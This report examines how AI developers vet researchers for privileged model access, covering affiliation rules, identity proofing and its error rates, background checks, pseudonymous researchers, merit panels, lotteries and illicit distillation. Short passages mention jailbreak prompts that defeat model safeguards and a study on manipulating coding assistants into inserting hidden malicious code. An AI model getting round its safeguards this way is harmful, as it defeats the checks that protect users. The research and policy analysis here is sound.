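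Each pass of the study found only three institutional requirements hidden from applicants across all ten programs, which didn't support its initial hypothesis that there would be many. The programs were less clear about what happens after an award. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results.

The two passes disagreed about other questions. One counted 54 stated eligibility conditions and the other 37, largely because a form with several parts can count as one condition or as many. Cohen's kappa for these counts was only 0.231, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One pass found five programs that failed to assign liability, and the other found seven.

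In eight or nine of the ten programs, recipients had no clear way to use their award as intended without further action by an institution, but most of these cases reflect vague wording. One of the two passes confirmed a barrier in only one program, Anthropic's team plan, and the other confirmed none. Lavinda presents the totals as a mix of confirmed, possible and unclear cases.

The second part of the study follows a single award, a 25-seat workspace at an unnamed US university, with Lavinda as principal investigator. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, including free ones. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific data, and what approval they would need. The system created a ticket automatically. Eighteen days later, nobody had answered the question, asked for documents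 or named a person who could decide. The university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the study.

One case can show that such a delay happens but not how often. Lavinda took part in the events, withheld the original documents to protect the university's identity, and gave the date of the request from memory or from records that aren't in the saved screenshots. Eighteen days is not especially long for a university to review a new supplier. The delay still matters because Anthropic's discount lasts 12 months from sign-up, and Anthropic can end it after 90 days without use.

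Universities can narrow the gap without approving every request. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* explains to principal investigators how to apply for the plan and how it fits with the university's accounts. Lavinda suggests that universities name someone to make the decision, state how long it should take and provide a way to appeal. Developers could report how many awards lead to use, and how quickly.

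Affiliation can help an applicant win the developer's approval, but it can also mean needing a second approval from the applicant's institution, whose main concern may be data protection or procurement rather than the value of the research. Independent researchers don't have to wait for an IT department, and Anthropic's rule about employer consent applies only to people who have an employer or institution.

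### Independent AI safety researchers

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of independent AI safety researchers, who include people living on grants and engineers who do research outside their day jobs. Without a count, nobody can say what share of good researchers an affiliation rule excludes.

Some people outside research institutions have done influential work. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published the "logit lens", a method for seeing what a language model would predict at each stage of its internal processing. The method needs access to a model's internals, which nostalgebraist had because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full the year before. The example supports releasing models openly, but it also shows that independent researchers can sometimes use open models instead of seeking privileged access. They can't, however, use an open model to check claims about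 a closed model's internals.

A fellowship is one way for independent researchers to gain a temporary affiliation. The Anthropic Fellows Program has supported more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. For a round with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic offered four months of funding and mentorship "regardless of previous experience". Fellows mainly use public APIs and open models, so the program provides money and guidance more than privileged access. They also work on Anthropic's priorities, so a fellowship is a poor substitute for independent funding if a researcher wants to investigate Anthropic.

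Other researchers use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages grants for people without their own organization. This gives a funder someone to pay but may not satisfy an affiliation rule. OpenAI's credits are for nonprofits that conduct research, and the EU definition requires the organization's primary goal to be research, or education that includes research. A sponsor that mainly does bookkeeping would probably not meet either requirement.

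A host institute can offer an independent researcher a visiting post, with a title and an email address. The Commission's phrase "any other form of legal association" seems broad enough to include a visiting researcher with a written agreement. OpenAI lets approved academics invite collaborators from other academic institutions, so an institutional email address can be valuable even to someone who can't apply. But a host that provides only a title has little control over the researcher's computer or conduct, and the post becomes weaker evidence for screeners as such posts become easier to get.

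### Keeping the filter or replacing it

The main arguments for an affiliation rule are that it makes vetting easier and more consistent. A company can check thousands of university email addresses quickly, while judging a stranger's research takes time and expertise. A clear rule also limits favoritism. Under Article 40, for example, a platform can't reject a critic by declaring them not a serious scholar. An institution can also investigate a complaint long after the developer has stopped following the project. These advantages justify the rule for some small subsidies, where an excluded researcher loses perhaps $1,000 in credits.

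Cost is a less convincing reason for large programs to require an affiliation. Spending ten minutes on each of OpenAI's 13,000 applications would take about 2,170 hours, or roughly a year for one full-time employee. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million to outside science through 2027. It could afford to read applications from independent researchers, or reserve some seats for them in its lottery. However, opening the program to everyone would attract more applicants and fraud.

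For riskier access, the best alternatives to requiring an affiliation supply the specific protections that affiliation is meant to provide. Under Article 40, a regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment, run by the platform or a third party, from which they can't extract the data. This protects the data better than a university's reputation does. Anthropic's usage-data pilot went further and showed researchers only categories and percentages, but it was open to only three outside institutions. Where such technical limits work as intended, there is less reason to require an affiliation.

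A researcher can still remember a dangerous technique after leaving a secure room, and someone still has to answer for misuse. An independent applicant could sign a personal contract, provide examples of past work and name established researchers as references. But references favor people with good connections, and a contract does little to deter someone who intends to disappear. Identity checks also matter more for independent applicants, because no university has confirmed that they are real people.

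## Identity checks, background checks and pseudonymous researchers

Identity proofing is how an organization that grants access links an online application to a real person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the US government's standard for it. The standard guides federal agencies, and private companies can choose to adopt it.

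### From document to account

Suppose a bug bounty hunter applies to a verification program and sends a photo of her driver's license. The checker, often a contractor, collects enough details to single out one person. It examines the license for signs of forgery and compares the details with a reliable record, such as a government database. It then compares the photo on the license with a selfie, and uses a liveness test to look for signs that the selfie shows a person at the camera and not a picture or a mask. Finally, the checker links the result to her account.

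A pass at each step proves less than it may seem to:

| Step | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting details | The details point to one person | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Checking the document | The document looks genuine and agrees with other records | Whether it belongs to the applicant |
| Matching the face | The applicant looks like the document's owner and appears to be live | Whether the applicant is acting for someone else |
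| Binding the account | The person who passed can sign in | Who uses the account afterwards |

No step in identity proofing shows what the applicant intends. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues does not cover decisions about who is suitable for a service. An applicant with a valid passport and no criminal record can go on to commit a crime. Identity proofing is still useful because it lets a developer sue or report a user by name and makes it harder for a banned user to return under another identity.

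NIST defines three identity assurance levels. Level 1 requires one piece of evidence, and face matching is optional. It is meant to stop invented identities and automated mass sign-ups. Level 2 adds protection against stolen documents and basic forgeries. According to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, it usually requires two pieces of evidence, though one is enough if the checker can verify its data cryptographically. At level 3, the applicant goes to a site that the checker controls, deals directly with a trained agent and gives a biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint.

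Under these rules, a plastic driver's license and a selfie reach only level 1. That level seems reasonable for defensive work, which carries less risk. A developer could feasibly require level 3 for a tier limited to 25 people, but applicants who live far from the nearest site would have to spend time and money on the trip.

### How often identity checks fail

The US General Services Administration tested remote identity verification from start to finish on people with genuine documents. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people, who used their own phones to photograph an identity card and themselves for each of five commercial products. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

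If 1,000 honest researchers applied through the best product, about 105 would fail on the first attempt. A program that allows a second attempt or has staff review failures would turn away fewer of them. The study may understate the problem because it left out people who gave up partway through.

One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. A third product rejected more than half of all participants, but the researchers flagged no group for it, so a product can treat groups equally and still be nearly useless. The researchers may have missed some differences, since only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin tones and three products nearly reached the limit for that group.

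NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains why face recognition errors differ between demographic groups. Wrongful rejections depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height distorts the face of someone very tall or short. False matches between two people happen even with excellent photographs, partly because developers may train an algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Better cameras would therefore do more to prevent wrongful rejections of honest applicants than to stop lookalikes from passing the check.

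The Department of Homeland Security tested the parts of the process separately to find out how many impostors get through. In the face-matching test, 1,632 volunteers used three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five of 16 systems met all the department's goals. For the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Only seven systems kept such errors acceptably low, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. These errors can still be very rare in absolute terms. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 in 250,000 comparisons of this kind.

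Document checking went much worse. The department tested seven systems on identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many forgeries. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, so strictness alone doesn't make a check secure.

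Liveness tests, which check that a real person is in front of the camera, varied widely in effectiveness. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems tested by the US Department of Homeland Security. Only one of the 12 systems that require only a photo met the department's minimum standard for catching fakes. Of the six that require the user to do something, one caught every fake but rejected about 6% of real people.

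The department doesn't name the vendors, and neither does the General Services Administration. Unless a vendor identifies itself, an applicant can't look up the error rate of the product that will be used to check them. AI is also making the checks harder. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warned that realistic avatars were undermining selfie and live-video checks, and asked standards bodies to test for this. NIST's 2025 standard includes requirements for detecting forged media.

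### Businesses and background checks

When an organization applies, the checker has to verify both the business and the person applying on its behalf. Anthropic asks for the organization's legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant's identity details. A public registry can confirm that the company exists, but criminals can register companies too, and the registry may not show who really controls the company or whether the applicant has authority to act for it.

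Anthropic's application guide doesn't say what the background checks for its two higher cyber tiers must include, so one firm might search ten years of court records in several countries while another searches one database.

A commercial background check is mostly a search of existing records. An employer usually hires a screening company to look for criminal convictions, check sanctions lists and contact former employers and schools. Some employers add a credit report. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the employer to get the person's written permission and to give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

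A background check can find a fraud conviction or an invented degree, but not a crime that nobody reported, and it often misses records from countries that the screening company didn't search. A clean result is also weak evidence about a 22-year-old, who has had few years in which to acquire a record. The check is reliable only if the identity proofing before it was. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative whose background check came back clean because it was run on a stolen American identity.

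A government security clearance goes further than an ordinary background check. In the United States, an agency or contractor has to sponsor the applicant for work that requires a clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, relatives, debts, drug use and past addresses. Investigators compare the answers with records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the case against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

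For a security clearance, the government both investigates the applicant and makes the decision, whereas a screening company reports what it found and leaves the decision to the employer. The government considers whether someone might betray a secret or give in to pressure, which comes closer to assessing intent than a search for convictions does. Officials can still misjudge people, as they did with Jack Teixeira, a US airman with a top-secret clearance who posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. Clearances can also take months and are mostly limited to citizens, so a developer that required them would exclude most of the world's researchers.

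### Tying access to the verified person

Identity checks fail when an account is stolen or borrowed, because the person using it was never checked. Verification programs therefore try to make it hard for anyone but the verified person to use the account.

A hardware security key is a device that holds a secret and uses it to answer sign-in requests. The secret never leaves the device, so a remote attacker can't copy it as they could a password. When an individual member of Daybreak registers a key, OpenAI has the key send signed information confirming that it is an approved type. If the member later turns off the required security settings or removes the last approved key, OpenAI can withdraw access. The member then has to fix the settings and verify their identity again. The second identity check makes sense because OpenAI can't be sure who controlled the account in between.

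Strong binding also makes mistakes harder to fix. A member who loses their keys can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but must wait 48 hours to complete it. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good, and OpenAI's support staff can't override this. NIST recommends that people register at least two ways to sign in.

Software needs a different kind of protection, since a program can't press a button on a security key. Many programs use an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic requires weekly replacement of these keys, which limits how long a leaked one stays useful. It recommends going further with Workload Identity Federation, in which the identity system of the company using the model verifies the program and the program receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to steal.

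These measures work better against account theft than against account lending. A verified person can still sign in and let a colleague type, and only a change in how the account is used might reveal it.

### What identity checks cost applicants

Identity checks often give an applicant's face photo and passport details to a contractor that the applicant didn't choose. Age verification also relies on such contractors. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that in US states that require age verification, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify ages. That provider often collects face photos, government IDs and the address of the site the person wants to visit, and this information may reach other companies.

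Collections of identity records attract thieves. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed a worse breach of the clearance system, the theft of background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The stolen data included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which can't be replaced as passwords can.

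Deleting the data quickly reduces the harm. The General Services Administration made the vendors in its study delete participants' data within 24 hours. A developer could keep only the result of the check, though it would then have less evidence if an applicant disputed a rejection or investigators later suspected a forgery.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and others have one that a particular product won't accept. NIST's standard offers alternatives to the usual checks. A trained "trusted referee" can decide cases that don't fit the rules, such as a recent change of name, and an "applicant reference" can vouch for who someone is. People who don't want a computer to scan their face can reach level 2 if an agent compares the photo by eye or if they return a code sent to their postal address. Post is slow, and a relative could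 intercept the letter. All these options take staff time, which is easier to justify for a few hundred security researchers than for millions of customers.

### Researchers known by their handles

Some well-known analysts of AI models publish under pseudonyms that readers can follow for years. One of them, nostalgebraist, devised the logit lens. Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as they grew. In *Simulators* (2022), janus proposed that a language model is best understood as a simulator of many characters, and the essay influenced how safety researchers discuss models' personalities. Pliny the Liberator, a red-teamer, publishes prompts that get past the safeguards of new models, often soon after release. These prompts show developers which weaknesses to fix, but until developers fix them, the prompts also help anyone who wants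 to misuse the models.

Readers can judge much of this work without knowing who did it. If someone posts a prompt that defeats a safeguard, others can try it. A pseudonym is a bigger problem when a finding depends on access that nobody else has, since readers then have to trust the researcher's account.

Some researchers hide their names because of an employer. The 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors, an easily recognized pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. She was then at Google, which had told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Others fear harassment at home from people who dislike their findings. Adler and colleagues add that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments express opinions without fear of retribution.

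The risk an identity check poses to pseudonymous researchers depends on whom they are hiding from. Someone who fears harassment can show a passport to a developer in private and keep publishing under a handle, as long as the developer and its contractors keep their name secret. A researcher hiding from a government takes a larger risk, because a court may order the company to hand over its records. A researcher who wants to criticize the developer may not want it to know their name.

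Pseudonymous researchers also have trouble using their track record. A researcher who has filed fifty good bug bounty reports under a handle has to reveal that the handle is theirs to get credit for the work, because it doesn't match the name on their passport.

### Alternatives to giving a developer a name

A third party could hold the researcher's name instead. It would check the researcher's documents, tell the developer that the person behind a handle had passed, and reveal the name only under agreed conditions, such as evidence of serious misuse. Bug bounty platforms already do part of this. They need payment details from the people they pay, but the companies that receive the reports may see only a handle. However, the third party would be an attractive target for hackers, and courts could order it to disclose names too. It would also need a fair way to decide when a developer's suspicion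 justifies unmasking someone. A developer that expects to be blamed for misuse may not want to leave that decision to others.

Reputation on a bug bounty platform can count in a pseudonymous researcher's favor. HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, raises a researcher's score for valid reports and lowers it for bad ones. But the score belongs to an account, so anyone who buys or borrows the account also gets the score. It is also of little use for vetting people who study how models behave and have never reported a software flaw.

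A community can vouch for its own members. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews identity systems that rely on people's judgments of one another, and centers on the question "Who verifies the verifier?" A small group can vouch for its own fake members, and an honest newcomer may know nobody who could vouch for them. A developer could discourage careless vouching by suspending the voucher's access when the person they recommended misuses a model, but people would then probably vouch only for close friends.

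The most technical alternative is a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer, such as a government, give each eligible person at most one credential. They also require that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that neither the services nor the issuer can connect that person's activities, even if they cooperate. The holder's device does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The holder keeps the same pseudonym at a given service, so the service can ban them without knowing their name, and they can't return with a new account.

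A personhood credential could help a developer enforce revocation against a pseudonymous researcher, but it wouldn't identify anyone the developer could sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone harmed by an AI agent can sue the person behind it only if that person is identifiable, and a personhood credential alone doesn't identify them. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that can include verified attributes such as institutional affiliation. A university employee could then prove that they work at a research institution without saying who they are, though this wouldn't help an independent researcher.

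Experience with Idena, a blockchain project that tried to give each person a single identity, suggests that limiting the number of credentials is not enough. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that although Idena verified real humans, "puppeteers" soon controlled many of them and, at best, paid them to keep proving they were unique. According to Porcelli's summary of their work, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022.

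Porcelli's own design builds on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents. A person shows their official identity data to one registered issuer and gets a limited number of anonymous tokens, which the issuer signs without seeing them. A token shows a website only that there is a person behind the visitor. People could still rent out their tokens, but the limit would cap how many different visitors one person could appear to be on a site.

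Porcelli considers one version deployable once the wallets are available, but it gives websites no lasting pseudonym, so a site can't keep out someone it has banned. A later version would fix this, but it depends on wallet features that don't exist yet. Both versions exclude people without an EU wallet. In both, a government could also cancel a person's identity data and stop them from getting new proofs, which would worry a researcher who is hiding their identity from that government.

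Personhood credentials would suit a program that gives each researcher $1,000 in credits, where applying twice is a common fraud. A developer offering a model that writes working exploits would probably still want to know the researcher's name, or have a third party know it.

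## Proposal review and merit panels

Identity checks can't show what an applicant wants to do, so the organization granting access can also ask for a proposal and have reviewers assess its value, its cost and sometimes its dangers.

### One application, from submission to award

Suppose a small university team asks Anthropic's AI for Science program for $40,000 in credits. The team works on gene therapy, which often uses a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Some patients have antibodies that block the virus, so the team wants Claude to help redesign the virus's outer shell so the antibodies don't recognize it. A similar method might help someone make a dangerous virus harder for the immune system to fight.

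The first check is for completeness. Under its August 2026 rules, Anthropic gives credits only to complete, compliant applications. The application must be the team's own original work, and the team must have the rights to everything it submits.

Anthropic then scores the answers. When it launched the program in 2025, it named three criteria: the researchers' contributions to science, the project's potential impact, and how much AI could speed up the work. Its own team, including subject experts, was to review the applications. Under the third criterion, an excellent project may be rejected if Claude would save it only a few hours. In its current rules, Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation" but gives no weights, so applicants can't tell how much each answer counts.

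Anthropic also carries out a biosecurity assessment of the application, looking for concerns about "accelerating harmful applications". Reviewers would presumably want to know whether the method also works on viruses that cause disease, and how much of it the team plans to publish. The rules don't make clear whether a bad result disqualifies a project or only lowers its score. If it only lowers the score, a dangerous project could still be accepted for its scientific promise.

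The highest-scoring eligible applications receive credits. A winner who doesn't reply within five business days may lose the place to an alternate. Anthropic may ask winners to return a signed statement of compliance and a publicity and liability release within 14 days. Anthropic's decisions are final.

Winning credits doesn't automatically relax the biology safeguards. In a July 2026 call for rare-disease projects, Anthropic (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits over six months and said that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. The gene-therapy team could win its credits and still need a second decision, on an exemption, before Claude would answer its most important questions.

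### A public panel for computing time

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot offers time on government-funded computers, as well as services from companies that include Anthropic and OpenAI. Applicants write up to three pages. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list six criteria for research projects:

1. fit with the pilot's focus areas;
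2. readiness and potential for progress in the near term;
3. feasibility of the technical approach;
4. need for the resources that the pilot offers;
5. the team's relevant knowledge and experience;
6. the estimate of the resources required, and its justification.

Review rounds take place about once a month, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee with members from every resource provider then matches the successful projects to machines or credits, and may change the amount. Applicants hear back within three months and wait another one to three weeks for their accounts.

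Reviewers for the NAIRR Pilot put more effort into checking arithmetic than most grant panels do. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows applicants a poor request for 18,000 hours on machines with four graphics processors each, or 72,000 processor-hours. The earlier experiments it cites add up to about 5,600 hours at most, and the request doesn't explain the difference. The paper's example of an excellent request multiplies the expected use of an OpenAI model by the model's price to justify $16,000 for a year. Even this request states a monthly cost of $1,335 when its own figures give $1,375.

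None of the six criteria concerns misuse. Applicants must disclose export-controlled code and health data, but mainly so that the pilot can find them a suitable machine. Leaving out misuse is reasonable for ordinary computing time, which a malicious applicant could rent elsewhere, but it would be a poor model for granting access to a system with relaxed safeguards.

The criterion on focus areas also ties merit to government priorities. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, emphasized safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including work to keep models in line with "societal values". By September 2025, the list of focus areas began with scientific discovery and had added automation and workforce training, though it still included interpretability, security and trust. The same proposal could therefore score differently in different years.

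The pilot has approved a large share of requests. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, an approval rate of at most 58%. Some of the remaining requests may still have been under review. By September 2026, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF).

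### A regulator's test of necessity

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator doesn't need to rank requests for platform data, because one researcher's use of the data doesn't leave less for others. It can approve every request that meets the conditions, including necessity and proportionality.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform recommends more dieting videos to teenagers who have already watched a few. She asks for two years of complete account histories, including private messages. The regulator judges necessity by considering whether less data would answer the question. She doesn't need the messages, and six months of viewing records from a sample of accounts might be enough. The regulator judges proportionality by weighing the value of the research against the intrusion on the teenagers. It might approve the smaller dataset, but only in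 a secure environment. An unoriginal study can pass both tests if it needs the data and helps people understand a systemic risk.

The regulator then sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. Vermeulen (2024), in *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, describes draft rules that also let the regulator consult independent advisers and the platform seek mediation at its own expense. The draft included a public overview of reasoned requests, which would show later applicants what tends to succeed. Vermeulen also notes that the draft left national regulators to interpret much of the test.

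| | Anthropic's AI for Science | NAIRR pilot | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which projects score highest? | Is the project sound, ready and in need of these resources? | Does the research need this data, and is the request proportionate? |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Reviewers, then a matching committee | A national regulator |
| Check for harm | Biosecurity assessment | No misuse criterion | Data-protection and security conditions |
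| Company's part | Makes every decision | Providers sit on the matching committee | Platform can seek changes or mediation |

### How far reviewers agree

Merit panels are useful only if their scores depend more on the proposal than on who reads it. In the best-known test of this, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications in a replica of the process used by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research. The reviewers didn't agree about the quality of the applications, or about how to score a given number of weaknesses. As *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) explains, NIH had eventually funded every one of these applications, so the experiment tested whether reviewers could tell excellent from good, not good from bad. The same group had earlier found that discussion made different panels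 disagree more.

Agreement was still low when 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, so the absence of rejected proposals doesn't fully explain the result. Reviewers do better at recognizing weak work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones.

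Reviewers agree more at some funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of EU research grants, though it suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers 50,727 later proposals to the same scheme and reports more mixed results. All three reviewers' scores were within 10 points of one another on 25.3% of the proposals, while every pair of scores was more than 10 points apart on 12.0%.

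The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging reviews raises reliability from *r* for one review to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* reviews. The funders used about three to five reviews per application and reached 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good", they would have needed 8 to 14 reviews.

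By the same formula, two reviewers like the Norwegian ones would reach only 0.31 to 0.45. The NAIRR pilot requires at least two reviewers, but they may agree more often because much of their work is checking calculations. The pilot also approves many of its applicants, so its reviewers mainly have to find the weak proposals. A program that funds the best 5% needs reviewers to pick out the very strongest proposals, which is the judgment they make least consistently.

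Hiring outside experts wouldn't necessarily make scores more consistent. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement than average in reviews by outside experts. Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would also do little to reduce disagreement, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in it. Hesselberg and colleagues expect modest gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms, but note that some disagreement is useful because reviewers who think too much alike may miss the same problems.

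### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a version in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013. The main objection is that researchers and the public may lose trust in a system that appears not to reward merit.

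The British Academy has used partial randomization for small research grants since 2022. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. The gap stayed at two points, so their larger share of awards seems to come mostly from their larger share of applications rather than from better odds for each applicant.

In 2024, a German foundation for innovation in higher education held a lottery before peer review. It received 5,792 eligible summaries of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals, from which reviewers chose 152 projects. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.19 million in working time, compared with €13.13 million if everyone who wanted to had written a full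 proposal. These figures rest largely on applicants' own estimates of their hours. Applicants were almost evenly split on which system they preferred overall, but only 35% thought the lottery-first system was fairer.

A cheaper selection process doesn't necessarily choose better projects. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a trial that would compare projects chosen by lottery with those chosen by committee, based on their eventual benefit to patients. The results would take years to arrive. In the meantime, the savings may justify using a lottery for small subsidies, such as the academic seats that OpenAI planned to allocate by lot.

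### Proposals that may embarrass the developer

A company that awards credits for its own model may have to score a proposal to test whether that model gives dangerous medical advice. Anthropic bars its employees and their families from applying to its AI for Science program, which prevents self-dealing but not bias against critics. Because Anthropic has sole discretion over the awards, a critic who is turned down can't easily tell whether the proposal was weak or unwelcome.

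Developers have reasonable grounds for judging proposals themselves. They pay for the credits, and their staff know which experiments a model can support. They may also have a reason to approve critical research, if they want outsiders to find faults before customers do. As a compromise, outside reviewers could score merit while the developer keeps a veto on legal or security grounds and has to explain each veto to the reviewers. The reviewers would then notice if the developer kept vetoing its critics. This works less well if the developer chooses the reviewers and can replace them.

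Reviewers are also hard to find when the number of applications rises sharply. UKRI (2026), the UK's main public research funder, is piloting distributed peer review for AI proposals, in which applicants assess one another's work. This divides the reviewing among people who know the call well. But it would also share the details of risky methods with strangers, so it is a poor fit for dual-use research.

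Researchers can also get resources from a public body. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used the NAIRR pilot's computers to test whether AI coding assistants could be manipulated into inserting hidden malicious code. Companies have seats on the pilot's matching committee, but Dahan and colleagues write that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to stay invisible to partners outside government. This protects a critic who can work with open models, but not one who needs credits from the company under study, because that company must still see the request.

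### Projects that change before the panel decides

A NAIRR applicant may wait almost four months from submission to first use. By then, the developer may have replaced the model named in the proposal, or the team may have found a better experiment. Michael and Middelkoop advise researchers to apply only when they are ready to start immediately, but this is hard to follow when a decision can take three months.

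Two-stage review shortens the wait. The pilot's Start-Up projects need only an online form and an optional one-page document, and reviewers answer within two weeks. A team then gets up to three months on one resource and can use the results to support a full request. ACCESS (2026), a related NSF program for research computing, approves most requests in under 24 hours and uses its panel only for the largest projects, which need a ten-page proposal.

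The same approach could work for relaxed safeguards. The gene-therapy team could start with the ordinary model and record which legitimate questions it refuses. Reviewers could then use that record as evidence of what the team needs, and relax the safeguards only for the part of the work that needs it.

Projects also change after approval. If the team had to apply again for every new experiment, it would spend much of its six months waiting. A reviewer could instead approve a range of work in advance. For example, the team could try any number of shells for its harmless virus but would need new approval before applying the method to a virus that causes disease.

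### Judging danger as well as merit

Combining merit and safety in one score can let a promising project pass despite a safety concern. Suppose reviewers score each out of 10 and require an average of 6. A project with 10 for merit and 3 for safety passes with 6.5, while a safer project with 4 for merit and 7 for safety fails with 5.5. Reviewers can avoid this by requiring a minimum safety score first, then ranking the remaining projects on merit.

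Judging a proposal's scientific merit and judging its danger also require different knowledge. An expert in gene therapy may never have thought about weapons, and a security specialist may see a threat in routine laboratory work. The studies of reviewer agreement concern scientific merit, so they don't show whether reviewers are any more consistent about danger.

Averaging reviewers' judgments is a bad way to handle disagreement about danger, because one reviewer may have noticed something the others missed. A safer rule is to send a proposal to specialists whenever any reviewer raises a concern. Suppose each reviewer independently notices 60% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Two reviewers would together catch 84% of the dangerous projects but flag 19% of the harmless ones. Rejecting that many harmless projects would be unfair, but giving them a second, closer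 review is tolerable.

A developer with too few specialists to review every proposal could hold a lottery first, as the German foundation did with its full proposals, and have the specialists review only the projects drawn. The lottery can't replace their review, because a malicious applicant is as likely to be drawn as an honest one.

Even a good specialist can assess only the project as the proposal describes it. Someone who plans to misuse a model will describe a harmless study, so proposal review is better at catching dangers that honest researchers have overlooked than at catching liars. A written plan can still help after the award. If the gene-therapy team started asking Claude about smallpox, staff monitoring the team's use could compare the questions with the work it had proposed.

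## Competitors and researchers with conflicts of interest

An applicant with a sound proposal may still have an employer or funder that creates a conflict of interest. Some applicants may want to steal a developer's secrets or copy its model. Others may be honest but have a financial reason to reach a particular conclusion. Restricting how applicants use the model can discourage copying, and publishing their funding helps readers judge the findings, but neither measure addresses both problems.

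### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. A developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do it with ordinary paid access, without seeing the teacher's internals.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's abilities and reproduce them in another model without authorization. Anthropic had first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026. In September it reported more, by seven labs based in China, and gave totals for five of them:

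| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
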